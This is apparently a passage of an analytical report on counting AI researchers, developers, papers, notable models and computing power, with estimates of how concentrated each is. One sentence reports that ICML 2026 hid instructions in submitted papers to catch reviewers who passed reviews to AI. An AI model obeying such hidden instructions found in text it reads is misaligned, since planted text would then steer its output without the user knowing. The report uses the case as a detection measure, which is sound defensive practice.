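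*Self-confessed Fabrications and Rise of TBDs* (Shah, 2026) lists 20 submissions to ICLR 2027 and ten arXiv papers with unfilled blanks or with notes admitting that the results were invented placeholders. Shah checked the examples by hand and does not claim that AI wrote them or that anyone meant to deceive. The 20 submissions are a tiny share of the reported total, but his method could find only papers whose authors had left the blanks or notes in.

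### Limits on submissions

arXiv received 9,869 papers in September 2016, 20,569 in September 2024 and 40,363 in September 2026, as Boboris (2026), in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*, reports. The first doubling took eight years and the second took two. These totals include physics, mathematics and every other subject on the site. The Insider (2026) reports that the artificial intelligence category grew more than sixfold in the last two years.

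On 1 October 2026, arXiv began limiting each person to two submissions a month. It had already limited people to three papers awaiting moderation at once. Rejected papers count toward the monthly limit. A paper with several authors counts only against the person who uploads it, so a group of five can still submit ten papers a month by taking turns. Boboris calls the policy a stopgap while arXiv improves its moderation. If the monthly totals fall in late 2026, the limit alone may explain the drop.

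ICLR 2027 limits each author to 20 papers, of which at most one may lack a qualified reviewer among its authors. To qualify, a person needs at least one accepted paper at a listed AI conference or journal. When authors exceed either limit, the organisers reject papers at random until everyone complies.

The limit of 20 affects almost nobody, since fewer than 0.2 percent of ICLR 2026 authors submitted more. The limit on newcomers matters more, because a newcomer can submit only one paper with other newcomers but as many as 20 with an experienced coauthor. The chairs acknowledge that this encourages experienced researchers to offer "gift authorships" on work they did not do. Both limits were in force when the reported 60,000 papers arrived, so they cannot have caused the rise and may have hidden part of it.

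### Whether more authors can explain the jump

The arXiv data showing that nearly all growth came from more authors end in 2025. The ICLR chairs provide some evidence that newcomers still contributed to growth after that. They write that much of the recent rise in submissions to machine learning conferences comes from papers with no author qualified to review. At ICLR 2026, about 20 percent of submissions (about 3,900) had no author on the final reviewing committee.

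ICLR received 7,922 more submissions in 2026 than in 2025. Those papers would account for only half of the increase even if there had been none like them in 2025. The other 15,600 submissions in 2026 each had at least one committee member among their authors, and they outnumbered all 2025 submissions by 35 percent.

The 3,900 papers may also come from fewer people than it seems, because about 40 percent had authors who submitted several papers of this kind. The chairs report that ICLR desk-rejected a quarter of the 3,900 and accepted those it fully reviewed at about half the rate of papers with a committee member as an author, though many were excellent. These shares must be approximate, since a quarter of 3,900 is 975, more than the 779 desk rejections ICLR reported for the whole conference.

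arXiv's experience points to higher output per person. Boboris writes that open repositories are seeing a sharp increase in submissions per author per month, and that AI tools are helping to drive it. According to The Insider, Thomas Dietterich, who chairs arXiv's editorial advisory council, attributes many of the low-quality papers to a relatively small share of authors. Neither gives a figure for output per author, so this is still the testimony of people who run the site, not a measurement.

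Growth in the number of authors probably doesn't explain the latest jump alone. With the same output per author and the same number of authors per paper, ICLR's author count would have had to triple in a year to produce 60,000 papers. But the number of active authors in arXiv computer science took four years to double.

Counting the distinct authors on ICLR's 2026 and 2027 submissions would help show how much of the growth came from more authors. If their number doubled while submissions grew 3.07-fold, more authors would account for log 2 ÷ log 3.07, or 62 percent, of the growth, and higher average credit per author for the other 38 percent. The names become public after the decisions. Every author must have a profile on OpenReview, the reviewing website, which should make it easier to tell apart people with the same name.

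The new limits make even this comparison less reliable. A person with five AI-written papers now has a reason to submit them under five friends' names or to recruit an experienced coauthor, and either choice would look like growth in the number of authors.

arXiv records from before October 2026 avoid the problem. One could take everyone who had posted a machine learning paper before 2025 and compare how many papers they posted in September 2025 and in September 2026. Most of these people would not have needed a new endorsement under the January 2026 rule, and the monthly limit did not yet apply. If they posted twice as many papers, credited fractionally, higher output would explain much of the jump. If their output was flat and first-time authors supplied most of the extra papers, the field really would be gaining authors faster than before, though AI tools might be the reason they could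 finish a paper.

### Attendance and reviewer rosters

Attendance counts people directly. The NeurIPS fact sheet (NeurIPS, 2025) lists 1,354 participants for 2010, 13,000 for 2019 and about 26,400 for 2025, roughly double the 2019 figure. Attendance had already reached 22,823 in 2020, when the meeting was entirely online, but dropped to 15,390 in 2022.

Location and price can change attendance more than the size of the field does. ICLR's attendance fell from 11,137 in 2025 to 9,954 in 2026, while submissions rose by 68 percent. ICML's attendance rose from a little over 8,000 in Vancouver to 22,789 in Seoul, and its in-person places sold out for the first time. A change in the number of researchers could not explain both the fall and the rise. Visas also affect attendance. 雷峰网's *IJCAI 2026 复盘局* describes an AI conference where Chinese authors submitted the most papers but many could not travel.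 NeurIPS 2026 will meet in Sydney, Atlanta and Paris at almost the same time, so its attendance won't be comparable with that of earlier years.

Conference attendance is a poor guide to how many people do research, because it includes entrepreneurs and engineers who may have submitted nothing and leaves out coauthors who stay at home.

A reviewer roster lists distinct people whom organisers consider competent to judge a paper. NeurIPS's review of its 2025 process gives 20,518 reviewers, while its fact sheet gives 21,921, probably because the fact sheet covers more than the main track. ICLR listed 18,325 reviewers in 2025 and 21,674 in 2026, a rise of 18 percent.

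The size of a conference's reviewer roster depends on who has to serve. Gan and Gan found that ICLR's roster more than doubled between 2024 and 2025, the first year the conference required authors to review. Area chairs, who weigh each paper's reviews and help decide on it, were exempt from the requirement, and their number rose by only 32 percent. The number of area chairs then nearly doubled in 2026, from 823 to 1,634. The supply of experienced researchers cannot have changed that abruptly, so most of the change must reflect recruitment. In 2025, NeurIPS filled more area chair posts with people who had nominated themselves and were new to the job.

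Some listed reviewers do little or none of the work. Of the 21,674 reviewers ICLR listed for 2026, 18,054 submitted reviews. Some reviewers also delegate the task to AI. To detect this, ICML 2026 hid instructions in the papers it sent out, and Semafor's *AI conference rejects papers over AI use* reports that the conference caught about 2 percent of authors using AI for reviews where the rules forbade it.

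The count of 18,054 is still the most useful figure in these conference records for estimating the minimum number of experienced researchers. It includes each person once, however many papers they submit, and a surge in generated papers would not raise it directly. Adding it to the NeurIPS roster would double-count the many people who review for both. It also leaves out experienced researchers who submit elsewhere and people who build AI systems at companies and no longer submit papers.

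## Counting the people who build systems without publishing

Author lists and submission totals miss much of industry, where a person can spend years building AI systems without appearing on a paper. Publishing a method reveals it to competitors, and most of the engineers who prepare data, keep training runs going or fit models into products have no reason to write a paper. Employment records, job postings and online career profiles can fill part of the gap, but each is also incomplete.

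### How much publishing falls after a move to industry

US payroll records provide some of the best evidence on what happens when researchers join companies. In *Attention (And Money) Is All You Need*, Akcigit, Chikis and colleagues (2026) linked authors in a large publication database to Census Bureau employment records that cover over 95 percent of private-sector jobs. They counted 42,000 AI researchers between 2001 and 2021, defined as people whose main publication field was AI or one of six related fields, such as computer vision. This figure includes people who never left a university, so it doesn't measure how many moved to companies.

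To measure the effect of moving to industry, the study compared academics who did so with academics who moved to another academic job. Three years after the move, those in industry wrote about 65 percent fewer papers a year relative to those who stayed in academia, and were 30 percentage points less likely to publish anything in a given year. About 65 percent of them had published in a typical year before moving, so a yearly author count would miss nearly half of the people it would otherwise have included. Their patents rose by 530 percent, but from only 0.06 per person per year. About one in ten would have a patent in a given year, so patent records would miss most of the people who had stopped publishing.

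The comparison uses 13,500 yearly observations, or roughly 1,900 moves at seven years each, and the paper has not yet been peer reviewed. People who wanted to publish less may also have been the ones who chose industry. That would make it harder to tell whether companies cause the fall in publishing, but it doesn't affect a headcount, because these people disappear from author lists either way.

Miserocchi, Noray and Wu (2026) reached a similar result with different data in *The Race between Academia and Industry for AI Researchers*. They matched authors from 89 computer science conferences to online career profiles, then compared people who joined six large firms (Alphabet, Meta, Amazon, Apple, Microsoft and IBM) with people who took tenure-track university posts. Five years after the move, those who joined the firms published about 57 percent fewer papers relative to those who took university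 posts, and 46 percent fewer AI papers.

They estimate that about 1,050 AI papers a year are missing from the public record as a result. They caution that this may be too high, because researchers hoping for a job offer may publish more than usual beforehand, which would exaggerate the later fall. They found that having a paper accepted at ICLR raised an author's chance of moving to one of the six firms, where researchers publish less, by 2 to 6 percentage points over the next one to three years.

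Leaving out people who don't publish can make a count much too low. According to Akcigit and colleagues, 68 percent of AI researchers in the United States worked in industry by 2019, but industry produced only about 32 percent of the AI papers. Their data include about 12,000 academics around 2020. If industry's share of researchers matched its share of papers, there would be about 5,600 industry researchers, but the count from payroll records is 22,500.

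Even 22,500 is too low a count of the people who build AI systems in companies, because both studies include only people who have published at least once. Counting engineers who have never written a paper requires identifying them by their jobs.

### From job postings to 519,000 workers

Subbu Rathinam and Kinoshita started with job postings and applied the test of direct contribution described earlier to them. CSET explains that a cloud database administrator fails the test because that job provides general infrastructure. Many other studies count any posting that lists at least one AI skill, so they also include jobs where people only use AI tools.

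The researchers built a classifier, a program that separates postings for AI development jobs from all others. Experts first read 1,023 US postings and marked 230 as AI development jobs. The researchers then wrote more than 60 labelling rules. One rule accepted postings with the phrase "build machine learning pipelines", and another rejected postings with a job title like "attorney". For other rules, the researchers asked a language model questions, such as whether a business analyst would help develop an AI product or only build dashboards. Because the rules sometimes gave conflicting labels, the researchers used a statistical model to combine them into a provisional label for each of 50,000 postings, then trained the classifier on those labels.

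The researchers tested the classifier on 108 postings they had labelled by hand, and it classified about 92 percent correctly. They report 45 AI development jobs in the test set in their text but 63 in their table, and only 45 fits their reported error rates. If 45 is right, the classifier found 43 of those jobs and wrongly accepted 7 of the other 63 postings, so 86 percent of the postings it accepted were AI development jobs.

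That 86 percent does not apply to all US postings. AI development jobs made up 42 percent of the test set, but the classifier accepted only about 0.8 percent of postings from 2025. If it had wrongly accepted ordinary postings as often as it did non-AI postings in the test, it would have accepted more than 11 percent of them. Most ordinary postings, such as those for nurses or drivers, must be much easier to reject than the non-AI postings in the test.

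Even so, a very small error rate would matter. There were about 41 million postings in 2025, so wrongly accepting 0.2 percent of them would add some 80,000 false cases, a quarter of the year's total. Reading a few hundred randomly chosen accepted postings would give a much better estimate of how many are false.

The full dataset, from the labour-market company Lightcast, contains 484.6 million US job postings from January 2010 to February 2026. The classifier accepted about 1.6 million of them, including 331,445 from 2025. These figures are not counts of workers, because employers fill some jobs without advertising them and also post "ghost jobs" that they do not intend to fill.

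To estimate the number of workers, Subbu Rathinam and Kinoshita took each occupation separately and assumed that AI development made up the same share of its jobs as of its postings:

*W* = *s*₁*E*₁ + *s*₂*E*₂ + … + *s*ₖ*E*ₖ

Here *W* is the total number of AI development workers, *s* is the share of an occupation's postings that the classifier accepted, *E* is the number of people employed in that occupation, and *k* is the number of occupations. Between 2010 and early 2026, the classifier accepted 52 percent of postings for data scientists and 94 percent of those for machine learning engineers. At those rates, 100,000 data scientists would add 52,000 people to the total.

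The sum for March 2026 was about 519,000, or 0.3 percent of employed people in the United States. The worker data came from Lightcast's collection of online career profiles, but the classifier did not sort the profiles one by one, so the total is a statistical estimate rather than a count of identified individuals.

Subbu Rathinam and Kinoshita acknowledge that nobody has directly tested the assumption that AI roles make up the same share of an occupation's workers as of its job postings. The method would overcount a speciality that is growing faster than the rest of its occupation. Suppose an occupation employs 100,000 people, of whom 10,000 develop AI. If employers advertise 4,000 AI jobs and 12,000 others during the year, a quarter of the postings are for AI, and the method gives 25,000 AI workers, two and a half times the true number. The method would undercount AI workers where companies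 recruit them through personal contacts instead of advertisements.

### Sorting career profiles into tiers

*Talent in, Talent out* (2026), a brief from the European think tank Interface, classifies people instead of job postings. It identifies about 1.6 million people as the AI workforce, out of 616 million career profiles worldwide that the company Revelio Labs had collected by September 2025. The match with the 1.6 million US job postings is a coincidence.

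Interface divides these people into three tiers. Tier 0 covers people with an interest in AI or a non-technical job in the industry. Tier 1 covers software and data professionals who do not build advanced AI systems. Tier 2 covers researchers and engineers who develop, apply or study deep learning, the family of methods behind current AI models.

Tier 2 comes closest to CSET's AI development workers, but the boundaries differ. A data scientist who trains models without deep learning belongs in Tier 1, though the job may well meet CSET's definition. A project manager on an AI team may well meet it too, but would probably be in Tier 0 because the role is non-technical.

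Germany has just over 17,000 people in Tier 2, which is about 15 percent of its AI workforce, and the share in San Francisco is 14 percent. If the share were similar everywhere, about 230,000 of the 1.6 million would be in Tier 2. This is a rough guess, since the mix varies by country, but it is less than half of CSET's total for the United States alone. Most of that difference must come from the definitions and methods.

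A language model assigned the tiers, and it agreed with human judgement on 80 percent of 100 test profiles. Interface considers the totals more reliable than the individual labels. That is true if the mistakes cancel out, but they may not for a small tier. For example, suppose 10 of 100 people belong in Tier 2, and the model misplaces a fifth of each tier, half into each of the other two. It would correctly keep 8 people in Tier 2 but wrongly add 9 of the other 90, giving a count of 17 instead of 10.

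The brief also leaves out China's domestic workforce, because the profile sites that Revelio relies on have fewer users there. This is a serious gap for anyone judging whether a pause would hold, because many frontier models come from Chinese organisations. Interface's totals also can't show growth yet, because its two reports cover different sets of countries. *Technical Tiers* (2025) also covers 1.6 million people, but from 31 countries rather than the 84 in the 2026 brief.

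### Estimating the people on neither list

Author lists and career profiles each miss people, but the overlap between two lists can help estimate how many people are on neither. This method is called capture–recapture, named for how biologists count animals. They catch, mark and release some fish, then check what share of a second catch is marked.

For researchers, let *M* be the number of people on the first list, *C* the number on the second, *R* the number on both, and *N* the unknown size of the whole field. If being on one list has no bearing on being on the other, the share of authors who have a profile (*R*/*M*) should be about the same as the share of the whole field who have one (*C*/*N*). Rearranging gives the estimate:

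*N* ≈ *MC*/*R*

Suppose a country has 6,000 people who have published on machine learning and 8,000 whose career profiles describe machine learning work, with 2,400 people on both lists. The estimated total is 6,000 × 8,000 ÷ 2,400 = 20,000. The two lists together contain 11,600 different people, so about 8,400 are on neither.

The estimate fails when publishing and having a profile are correlated. If the true total is still 20,000 and the lists still have 6,000 and 8,000 people, but 4,000 authors have profiles because they are especially keen for employers to find them, the estimate drops to 12,000. It implies that only 2,000 people are on neither list, when there are really 10,000. If authors instead rely on university web pages and only 1,600 have profiles, the estimate rises to 30,000. In general, if authors are *k* times as likely to have a profile as the average person in the field,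 the formula gives *N*/*k*.

| Authors with a profile | Estimated size of the field | True size |
|---|---|---|
| 1,600 | 30,000 | 20,000 |
| 2,400 | 20,000 | 20,000 |
| 4,000 | 12,000 | 20,000 |

In machine learning, the correlation could plausibly be positive or negative, and two lists alone are not enough to tell which. Applying the formula separately to universities and companies would help if the correlation comes mainly from differences between the two. A third list, such as contributors to public code, would give three pairs of lists and so three estimates. If the estimates differed widely, at least some of the lists would be correlated.

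No version of the method can count people who have no chance of being on any list. If another 5,000 people in the invented country work for a military laboratory that forbids both papers and profiles, *M*, *C* and *R* stay the same, so the estimate is still 20,000 even though the field has 25,000 people.

Matching real lists creates further errors. Miserocchi and colleagues began with almost 900,000 author names and matched about 276,600 of them to career profiles. The other 69 percent include authors with no profile and authors whose profile the matching missed. Every missed match lowers *R* and raises the estimate. In the invented country, missing a tenth of the 2,400 matches would raise the estimate from 20,000 to about 22,200.

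The second list must also be limited to people in the field. Using all 616 million profiles with Miserocchi and colleagues' figures would give about 2 billion, which is a crude estimate of how many people in the world might have a career profile, not of how many are computer scientists.

### Why the worker and author counts differ

The United States has about 519,000 AI development workers by CSET's definition, while Li and colleagues found 308,583 people worldwide who posted a computer science paper on arXiv in 2025. Both figures can be right because CSET counts people by their jobs, while Li and colleagues count people who posted a paper.

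| Person | AI development worker in the US | arXiv computer science author in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Engineer in Seattle who fine-tunes models and has never written a paper | Yes | No |
| Doctoral student in Seoul who posted one paper in 2025 | No | Yes |
| Research scientist at a Californian company who posted one paper in 2025 | Yes | Yes |
| Engineer in Bengaluru who trains models and has never written a paper | No | No |

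Research scientists are probably a small minority of this US workforce of 519,000. Akcigit and colleagues found about 34,000 AI researchers working in the United States around 2020, including those at universities. Even if that number has since doubled, as the number of arXiv computer science authors did between 2021 and 2025, it would be only 13 percent of the workforce. The true share could be higher because Akcigit and colleagues could link only 63 percent of author entries on papers to employment records and left out people who publish mainly in other fields.

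Conferences, journals and funders can set conditions for authors, but most people who work in AI development would be affected only if their employers adopted similar rules. This limits what restraint in publishing could achieve.

Adding the two counts gives about 828,000, which is not the size of any useful group. The sum includes the Californian scientist twice and leaves out the engineer in Bengaluru. It also combines a March 2026 estimate of workers in one country with a worldwide count of authors on papers from 2025.

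A sensible total would count both groups in the same place and period and subtract the overlap. For the United States, that means adding AI development workers and US-based authors, then subtracting the authors who hold AI development jobs. Checking the jobs of a few hundred randomly chosen US-based authors against CSET's definition could give an estimate of the overlap. If 40 percent qualified, only the other 60 percent of US-based authors should be added to the 519,000 workers.

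## Measuring how unevenly output and computing power are spread

A headcount weights everyone equally, so a student who helped with one paper counts as much as a professor who wrote twenty, and a company with a few hundred chips counts as much as Google. Judging whether a small group could delay a capability also requires knowing the group's share of research and computing power. Economists have tools for measuring how unevenly things are spread, which they use mostly on incomes and markets.

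### Measures of concentration

Suppose five research groups publish 1, 2, 3, 6 and 8 papers, or 20 in all.

The simplest measure is the share held by the largest members. Here the most productive group has 8 of the 20 papers, or 40 percent. In a large population, the usual choice is the top one percent. If 200 authors share credit for 100 papers and the top two earn 6 and 4 credits, the top one percent has a 10 percent share. If everyone had the same output, that share would be 1 percent.

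A top share ignores differences among everyone below the cut. The Gini coefficient includes them by comparing every possible pair of members:

*G* = *D* ÷ (*n* × *T*)

Here *n* is the number of members, *T* is their total output, and *D* is the sum of the differences in output across all pairs of members. The five groups form ten pairs, whose differences add up to 36, so *G* = 36 ÷ (5 × 20) = 0.36. The coefficient is 0 when all members are equal and close to 1 when one member of a large population has everything.

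Another measure is the smallest number of members that together hold at least half of the total. The top two groups have 8 + 6 = 14 of the 20 papers, and the top group alone has fewer than half, so the answer is two.

The choice of measure matters when it is unclear who belongs to the population. Adding five groups that published nothing raises the Gini coefficient to 136 ÷ (10 × 20) = 0.68, although nobody's output has changed. The number of groups needed to account for half the output is still two. This kind of count is therefore the safest measure for computing power, because a huge number of organisations own no AI chips and there is no obvious rule for which of them to include.

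### The most productive authors

Li and colleagues define high-output authors as those with more than four papers in a year under fractional counting. Someone could qualify with five solo papers, or with 21 papers that each had five authors. The table groups 2025's high-output authors by their output in 2021.

| Output in 2021 | High-output authors in 2025 | Their papers in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| More than four papers | 558 | 5,893.3 |
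| Some, but no more than four | 1,712 | 10,154.7 |
| None on arXiv computer science | 242 | 1,306.2 |
| Total | 2,512 | 17,354.2 |

These 2,512 people were 0.8 percent of the 308,583 active authors. The total for all authors comes from the size and average credit of the new, returning and continuing groups:

203,928 × 0.328 + 36,574 × 0.493 + 68,081 × 0.988 ≈ 152,183

The high-output authors produced 17,354 of the year's 152,183 papers, or 11.4 percent. They averaged 6.9 papers each, compared with 0.44 for everyone else.

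The share of the top one percent must be slightly higher. One percent of active authors is 3,086 people, which is 574 more than the group already counted. None of those 574 had more than four papers, so they add at most 2,296 papers, and the top one percent produced at most 12.9 percent of the total. The true share is probably close to that, because the 574 rank just below the group's cutoff.

The group averages also give a minimum for the Gini coefficient. If every author in the three groups had produced their group's average, the coefficient for 2025 would be 0.25. Output varies a great deal within each group, so the real value must be higher.

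Some of the 2,512 high-output authors may be several people who share a name. If ten people called Wei Zhang each earned half a paper's credit, a count that treated them as one person would credit that person with five papers and wrongly add a high-output author. Looking up 100 of the 2,512 by hand would show how common the problem is.

### Widening gaps since 2021

High-output authors had a smaller share of the papers in 2021, about 7.1 percent. Li and colleagues calculate that these authors' output added 0.0209 more to the average per active author in 2025 than in 2021. Their contribution was 17,354 ÷ 308,583 = 0.0562 in 2025, so it was about 0.0353 in 2021. Dividing that by the 2021 average for all authors, 0.498, gives the 7.1 percent share.

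Output also became more uneven by other measures. Between 2021 and 2025, average fractional output fell by 1 percent, while its variance, which measures how far authors are from the average, rose by 61 percent. The Gini coefficient rose by 11.3 percent, which would, for example, raise a value of 0.50 to about 0.56. Both were the largest four-year increases since 2010.

Many newcomers, each with a small part in one paper, could produce this result without any change among established researchers. To test this, Li and colleagues ranked authors by their output in 2018–2020, divided them into twenty groups, and followed those who published in both 2021 and 2025. Output became more unequal within every group. Among the top 5 percent, 56 percent of authors raised their fractional output and 43 percent reduced it. The group's average rose by about a third, but its median rose by less than a tenth.

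This test probably exaggerates the change. Among people with similar records in 2020, output will tend to diverge as some become professors and others move to companies, and it has had longer to diverge by 2025 than by 2021. Ranking authors by their output in 2014–2016 and comparing 2017 with 2021 would show how much divergence is normal. The rise in inequality among all active authors doesn't have this weakness, but shared names could explain part of it, since a field with twice as many authors has more people with the same name.

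Li and colleagues suggest unequal access to advanced AI models, or unequal skill in using them, as possible causes, but they did not test either.

The most productive authors also change from year to year. Nine in ten of the 2,512 authors in the 2025 group were already publishing on arXiv in 2021, but only 558 of them, or 22 percent, had more than four papers that year. A pledge limited to high-output authors would therefore have gone out of date as fast as one signed by all authors.

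### Why output is a poor guide to influence

A person's paper count is a poor measure of their effect on which AI systems get built. If 200 people share the credit equally for a paper that describes a new frontier model, each gets 0.005 of a paper, even if they spent the whole year on it. A student who writes a minor paper with one friend gets 0.5, a hundred times as much.

The same problem affects comparisons between universities and companies. Stanford HAI found that, among 2024 AI publications with a known affiliation, universities produced 68 percent and companies produced 11.5 percent. But companies alone produced 87 of the 95 notable models of 2025.

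Citation counts can also understate industry's influence on AI. The number of papers from industry among each year's 100 most-cited AI publications fell from 19 in 2022 to 6 in 2024, while industry's share of notable models kept rising. Companies probably published less of their important work during those years.

Downloads are a more direct measure of influence on other developers. Stanford HAI uses data from Longpre and colleagues on Hugging Face, a site where people share models. Between March 2020 and August 2025, the 200 most popular models each week accounted for 49.6 percent of downloads. Download counts leave out models that developers keep on their own servers, including many of the most capable ones.

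### Papers by country and institution

Conference papers can be divided by country using the institutions their authors list. The published country counts for ICLR 2026, which accepted 5,355 papers, disagree because they use different units.

Dmytro Lopushanskyy analysed the institutions named on the accepted papers. According to *AI研究格局巨變*, a report from the Taiwanese financial news site 鉅亨網, he attributed 43.7 percent of the papers to mainland China, 31.9 percent to the United States, 7.7 percent to Hong Kong and 5.3 percent to Europe. Two countries therefore account for more than half of the papers, or just one if Hong Kong is counted as part of China, whose share is then 51.4 percent.

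SuanNi's *Tsinghua Tops ICLR 2026* gives 5,000 papers from Chinese institutions and 3,785 from American ones. The total of 8,785 is far more than the conference accepted. International collaboration could explain some of the excess, but the figures for oral papers show that this is not a simple count of papers. Oral papers are the roughly 4 percent of accepted papers that the conference selects for a talk, while most of the others appear as posters. BestHub's *ICLR 2026 by the Numbers* lists 222 oral papers from the United States, 158 from China, 85 from Europe and 84 from elsewhere. These add up to 549, but Paper Copilot lists only 223 for the whole conference.

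The larger totals probably count each institution on each paper. A paper by authors at Tsinghua and Peking universities would then count twice for China. The totals can't be used as counts of papers, but the shares may still be roughly right. AI World's *Most ICLR papers written in China* (2026) also counted affiliations. It attributed about 40 percent of those on poster papers to China and 30 percent to the United States. For oral papers, the shares were reversed.

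Institutions have much smaller shares. BestHub's five largest are Tsinghua (331 papers, or 6 percent), Shanghai Jiao Tong (240), Peking (231), Zhejiang (220) and the Chinese Academy of Sciences (206). Together the five have 1,228 papers, or 23 percent, or fewer if they wrote some jointly.

These figures also imply that it takes at least 13 institutions to account for half of the papers. Half of 5,355 is about 2,678, which is 1,450 more than the five have together. No other institution has more than 206, so reaching half would take at least eight more. The real number is probably well above 13, since Stanford had only 177 papers and MIT 167 in Lopushanskyy's count.

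### Organisations that build notable models

Epoch AI keeps a database of more than 3,700 machine learning models and marks some of them as notable. Our World in Data's *Affiliation of research teams building notable AI systems, by year of publication* gives the rule as it stood in November 2026. A model qualifies if it meets at least one of these conditions:

- it improved on the best existing results
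- other researchers cited it heavily
- it had more than a million monthly users
- it was historically significant
- it cost more than a million dollars to train

The cost condition favours companies, because a company can get a model onto the list just by spending a million dollars, while a university without that money has to qualify another way. The condition about users also favours companies, because they have products to put their models in. Some of industry's lead therefore comes from the definition. Removing the models that qualified only through cost or users would show how much.

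Stanford HAI counted 95 notable models for 2025, using a copy of the database made in February 2026. Industry produced 91.6 percent of them, after its share had grown steadily for a decade. Another five were collaborations between industry and academia, two came from other kinds of organisation, and only one came from academia alone.

Academics took part in more models than this suggests. Epoch AI labels a model a collaboration only if industry and academia each supply at least 30 percent of its authors, so a model with eight company authors and two university authors would not qualify. Universities and their institutes appear nine times in Stanford HAI's count by organisation. They must have shared some of these models with each other or supplied fewer than 30 percent of the authors.

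Universities have become much less prominent among the developers of notable models. Stanford and Tsinghua each contributed to 26 notable models between 2014 and 2025, and Carnegie Mellon to 25. In 2025, Tsinghua contributed to four, while Stanford and Carnegie Mellon contributed to at most one each.

The largest producers in 2025 were OpenAI with 19 notable models, Google with 12, Alibaba with 11 and Anthropic with 7. These four organisations produced 49 of the year's 95 notable models, just over half. From 2014 to 2025, the top five or six organisations produced half, depending on how many of their models were joint. Google led over that period with 191, followed by Meta with 86 and OpenAI with 59.

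Counting models can mislead in the same way as counting papers. A company may get five entries for releasing five versions of one system, while another gets only one for releasing a much stronger model. The count of 19 models for OpenAI and 7 for Anthropic is therefore weak evidence that OpenAI was further ahead.

In its research chapter, Stanford HAI reports 50 notable models from the United States in 2025, 30 from China and 5 from South Korea. The totals quoted earlier, 59 for the United States and 35 for China, are higher, perhaps because Epoch AI keeps adding models and the two counts use copies of its data from different dates. By either count, the United States accounts for more than half of all notable models, or close to it.

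The American share rises as the count becomes more selective, while the Chinese share shows no clear trend.

| What is counted | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| AI publications with a known country, 2024 | 12% | 29% |
| Accepted ICLR 2026 papers | 32% | 44% |
| Affiliations on ICLR 2026 oral papers | about 40% | about 30% |
| The 100 most-cited AI publications of 2024 | 46% | 41% |
| Notable models, 2025 | 53% | 32% |

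The rows use different rules for crediting international papers, so small differences between them mean little. But which country appears to lead in AI research depends on the row.

### Who owns the chips

Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* estimates how the world's AI computing power is divided, using company disclosures, analysts' estimates and news reports. It measures chips in H100-equivalents, which compare the number of 8-bit operations a chip can perform per second with that of Nvidia's H100. Google's TPUv7 can perform about 2.3 times as many as the H100, so a million TPUv7s count as about 2.3 million H100-equivalents.

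Epoch AI calculates that five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71 percent of the total computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024. Epoch AI's *Who owns the world's compute?* puts Google's share at around 25 percent, about three-quarters of it in chips that Google designed itself. The other four companies would then hold about 46 percent, so the smallest group that owns half of the total would be three or four companies, including Google.

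Nvidia's sales are a partial check on estimates of how concentrated computing power is. According to Epoch AI's *Methodology* (2026), four or five customers provided about half of Nvidia's data-centre revenue between 2024 and 2026. These sales are probably less concentrated than ownership of all chips, because Google relies mostly on its own chips.

The ownership estimates exclude chips smuggled into China despite US export controls, so the true share of the five companies is somewhat lower. Epoch AI also assigns jointly owned chips to owners informally and records most chips when the maker delivers them, which can be months before the chips are in use.

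The companies that own chips are not always the ones that use them. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* reports that OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use and rent most of it from cloud companies. A table of chip ownership would therefore show very little computing power for two of the leading frontier developers. It would also overstate Google's and Meta's research capacity, because both use many of their chips for advertising and other products, and Google rents some to customers.

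### The largest data centres

Total ownership doesn't show how much computing power a developer can bring together in one place. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) puts the Anthropic-Amazon site at New Carlisle first in November 2026, with about 1,037 megawatts of power for its computing equipment. SpaceX's Colossus 2 has about 946 megawatts, and OpenAI's Stargate site at Abilene has about 824, close to the 800 or so that the city of San Diego uses on average.

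Ranking data centers by power gives a different order than ranking them by computing capacity, because some chips do more computation per watt. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* ranks Colossus 2 as the largest by computing capacity. Huawei's site at Horinger in Inner Mongolia, which uses the company's own chips, has 7 percent as much capacity.

The record for computing capacity at one site has doubled every seven months since August 2024, according to Epoch AI. It rose from about 80,000 H100-equivalents that month to 300,000 by June 2025. At this rate, a record-holding site that never expanded would have 7 percent of the new record capacity 27 months later. A large university cluster bought with a single grant would shrink relative to the record at the same rate.

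### What universities have

Epoch AI's ownership estimates do not list universities separately. Most university chips would fall within the 29 percent that the five companies do not own. That 29 percent also includes chips owned by Chinese companies, smaller cloud companies and SpaceX's AI business, so the universities' share is far below 29 percent.

Stanford HAI puts the world's AI computing capacity at 17.1 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. For a rough sense of scale, dividing this equally among that year's 308,583 arXiv computer science authors would give each about 55. A university group of ten authors would have an equal share of about 550, so a group that size with 40 H100s would have 7 percent of its share. Much of the world's capacity serves customers, but even if only a tenth went to research, the group's equal share would be 55 H100s.

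Less computing power does not mean proportionally worse models. Stanford HAI cites Olmo 3.1 Think 32B, from the nonprofit Allen Institute for AI. It has 32 billion parameters, while xAI's Grok 4 has about 3 trillion. The smaller model achieved comparable results on several tests, including a difficult school mathematics competition, largely because its developers chose their training data carefully. However, matching an existing model on some tests is much easier than being the first to reach a new capability.

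### Comparing papers with chips

A fair comparison of how papers and chips are spread needs to count both by organisation. Comparing 2,512 authors with five companies would exaggerate the difference in concentration, because each company pools the chips that thousands of employees and customers use.

| What is divided | Largest holder | Five largest | Number needed for half |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted ICLR 2026 papers | Tsinghua, 6% | at most 23% | at least 13 |
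| Notable models, 2025 | OpenAI, 20% | at most 57% | 4 |
| AI computing power, end of 2025 | Google, about 25% | 71% | 3 or 4 |

The five largest owners' share of chips is at least three times the five largest institutions' share of ICLR papers. It also takes at least three times as many institutions to account for half the papers as owners to account for half the chips. The true gap is probably larger, because joint papers inflate the top institutions' share. However, ICLR is only one selective conference, and another might give a different figure.

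The five companies' share of chips has also grown quickly, by 8 percentage points in seven quarters, or about 4.6 points a year. The share of papers from high-output authors grew by about 1.1 points a year between 2021 and 2025, though that measures concentration among people rather than organisations.

Between early 2024 and the end of 2025, the share of the world's computing power owned by everyone outside the five companies fell from 37 to 29 percent, but the amount they owned grew more than fivefold. According to Stanford HAI's figures, world capacity rose from about 2.5 million H100-equivalents to 17.1 million, so the amount owned by outsiders rose from roughly 0.9 million to about 5 million. If a dangerous capability takes a fixed amount of computing power to reach, outsiders came closer to having enough even as the five companies pulled further ahead.

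## Counting the teams able to train a frontier model

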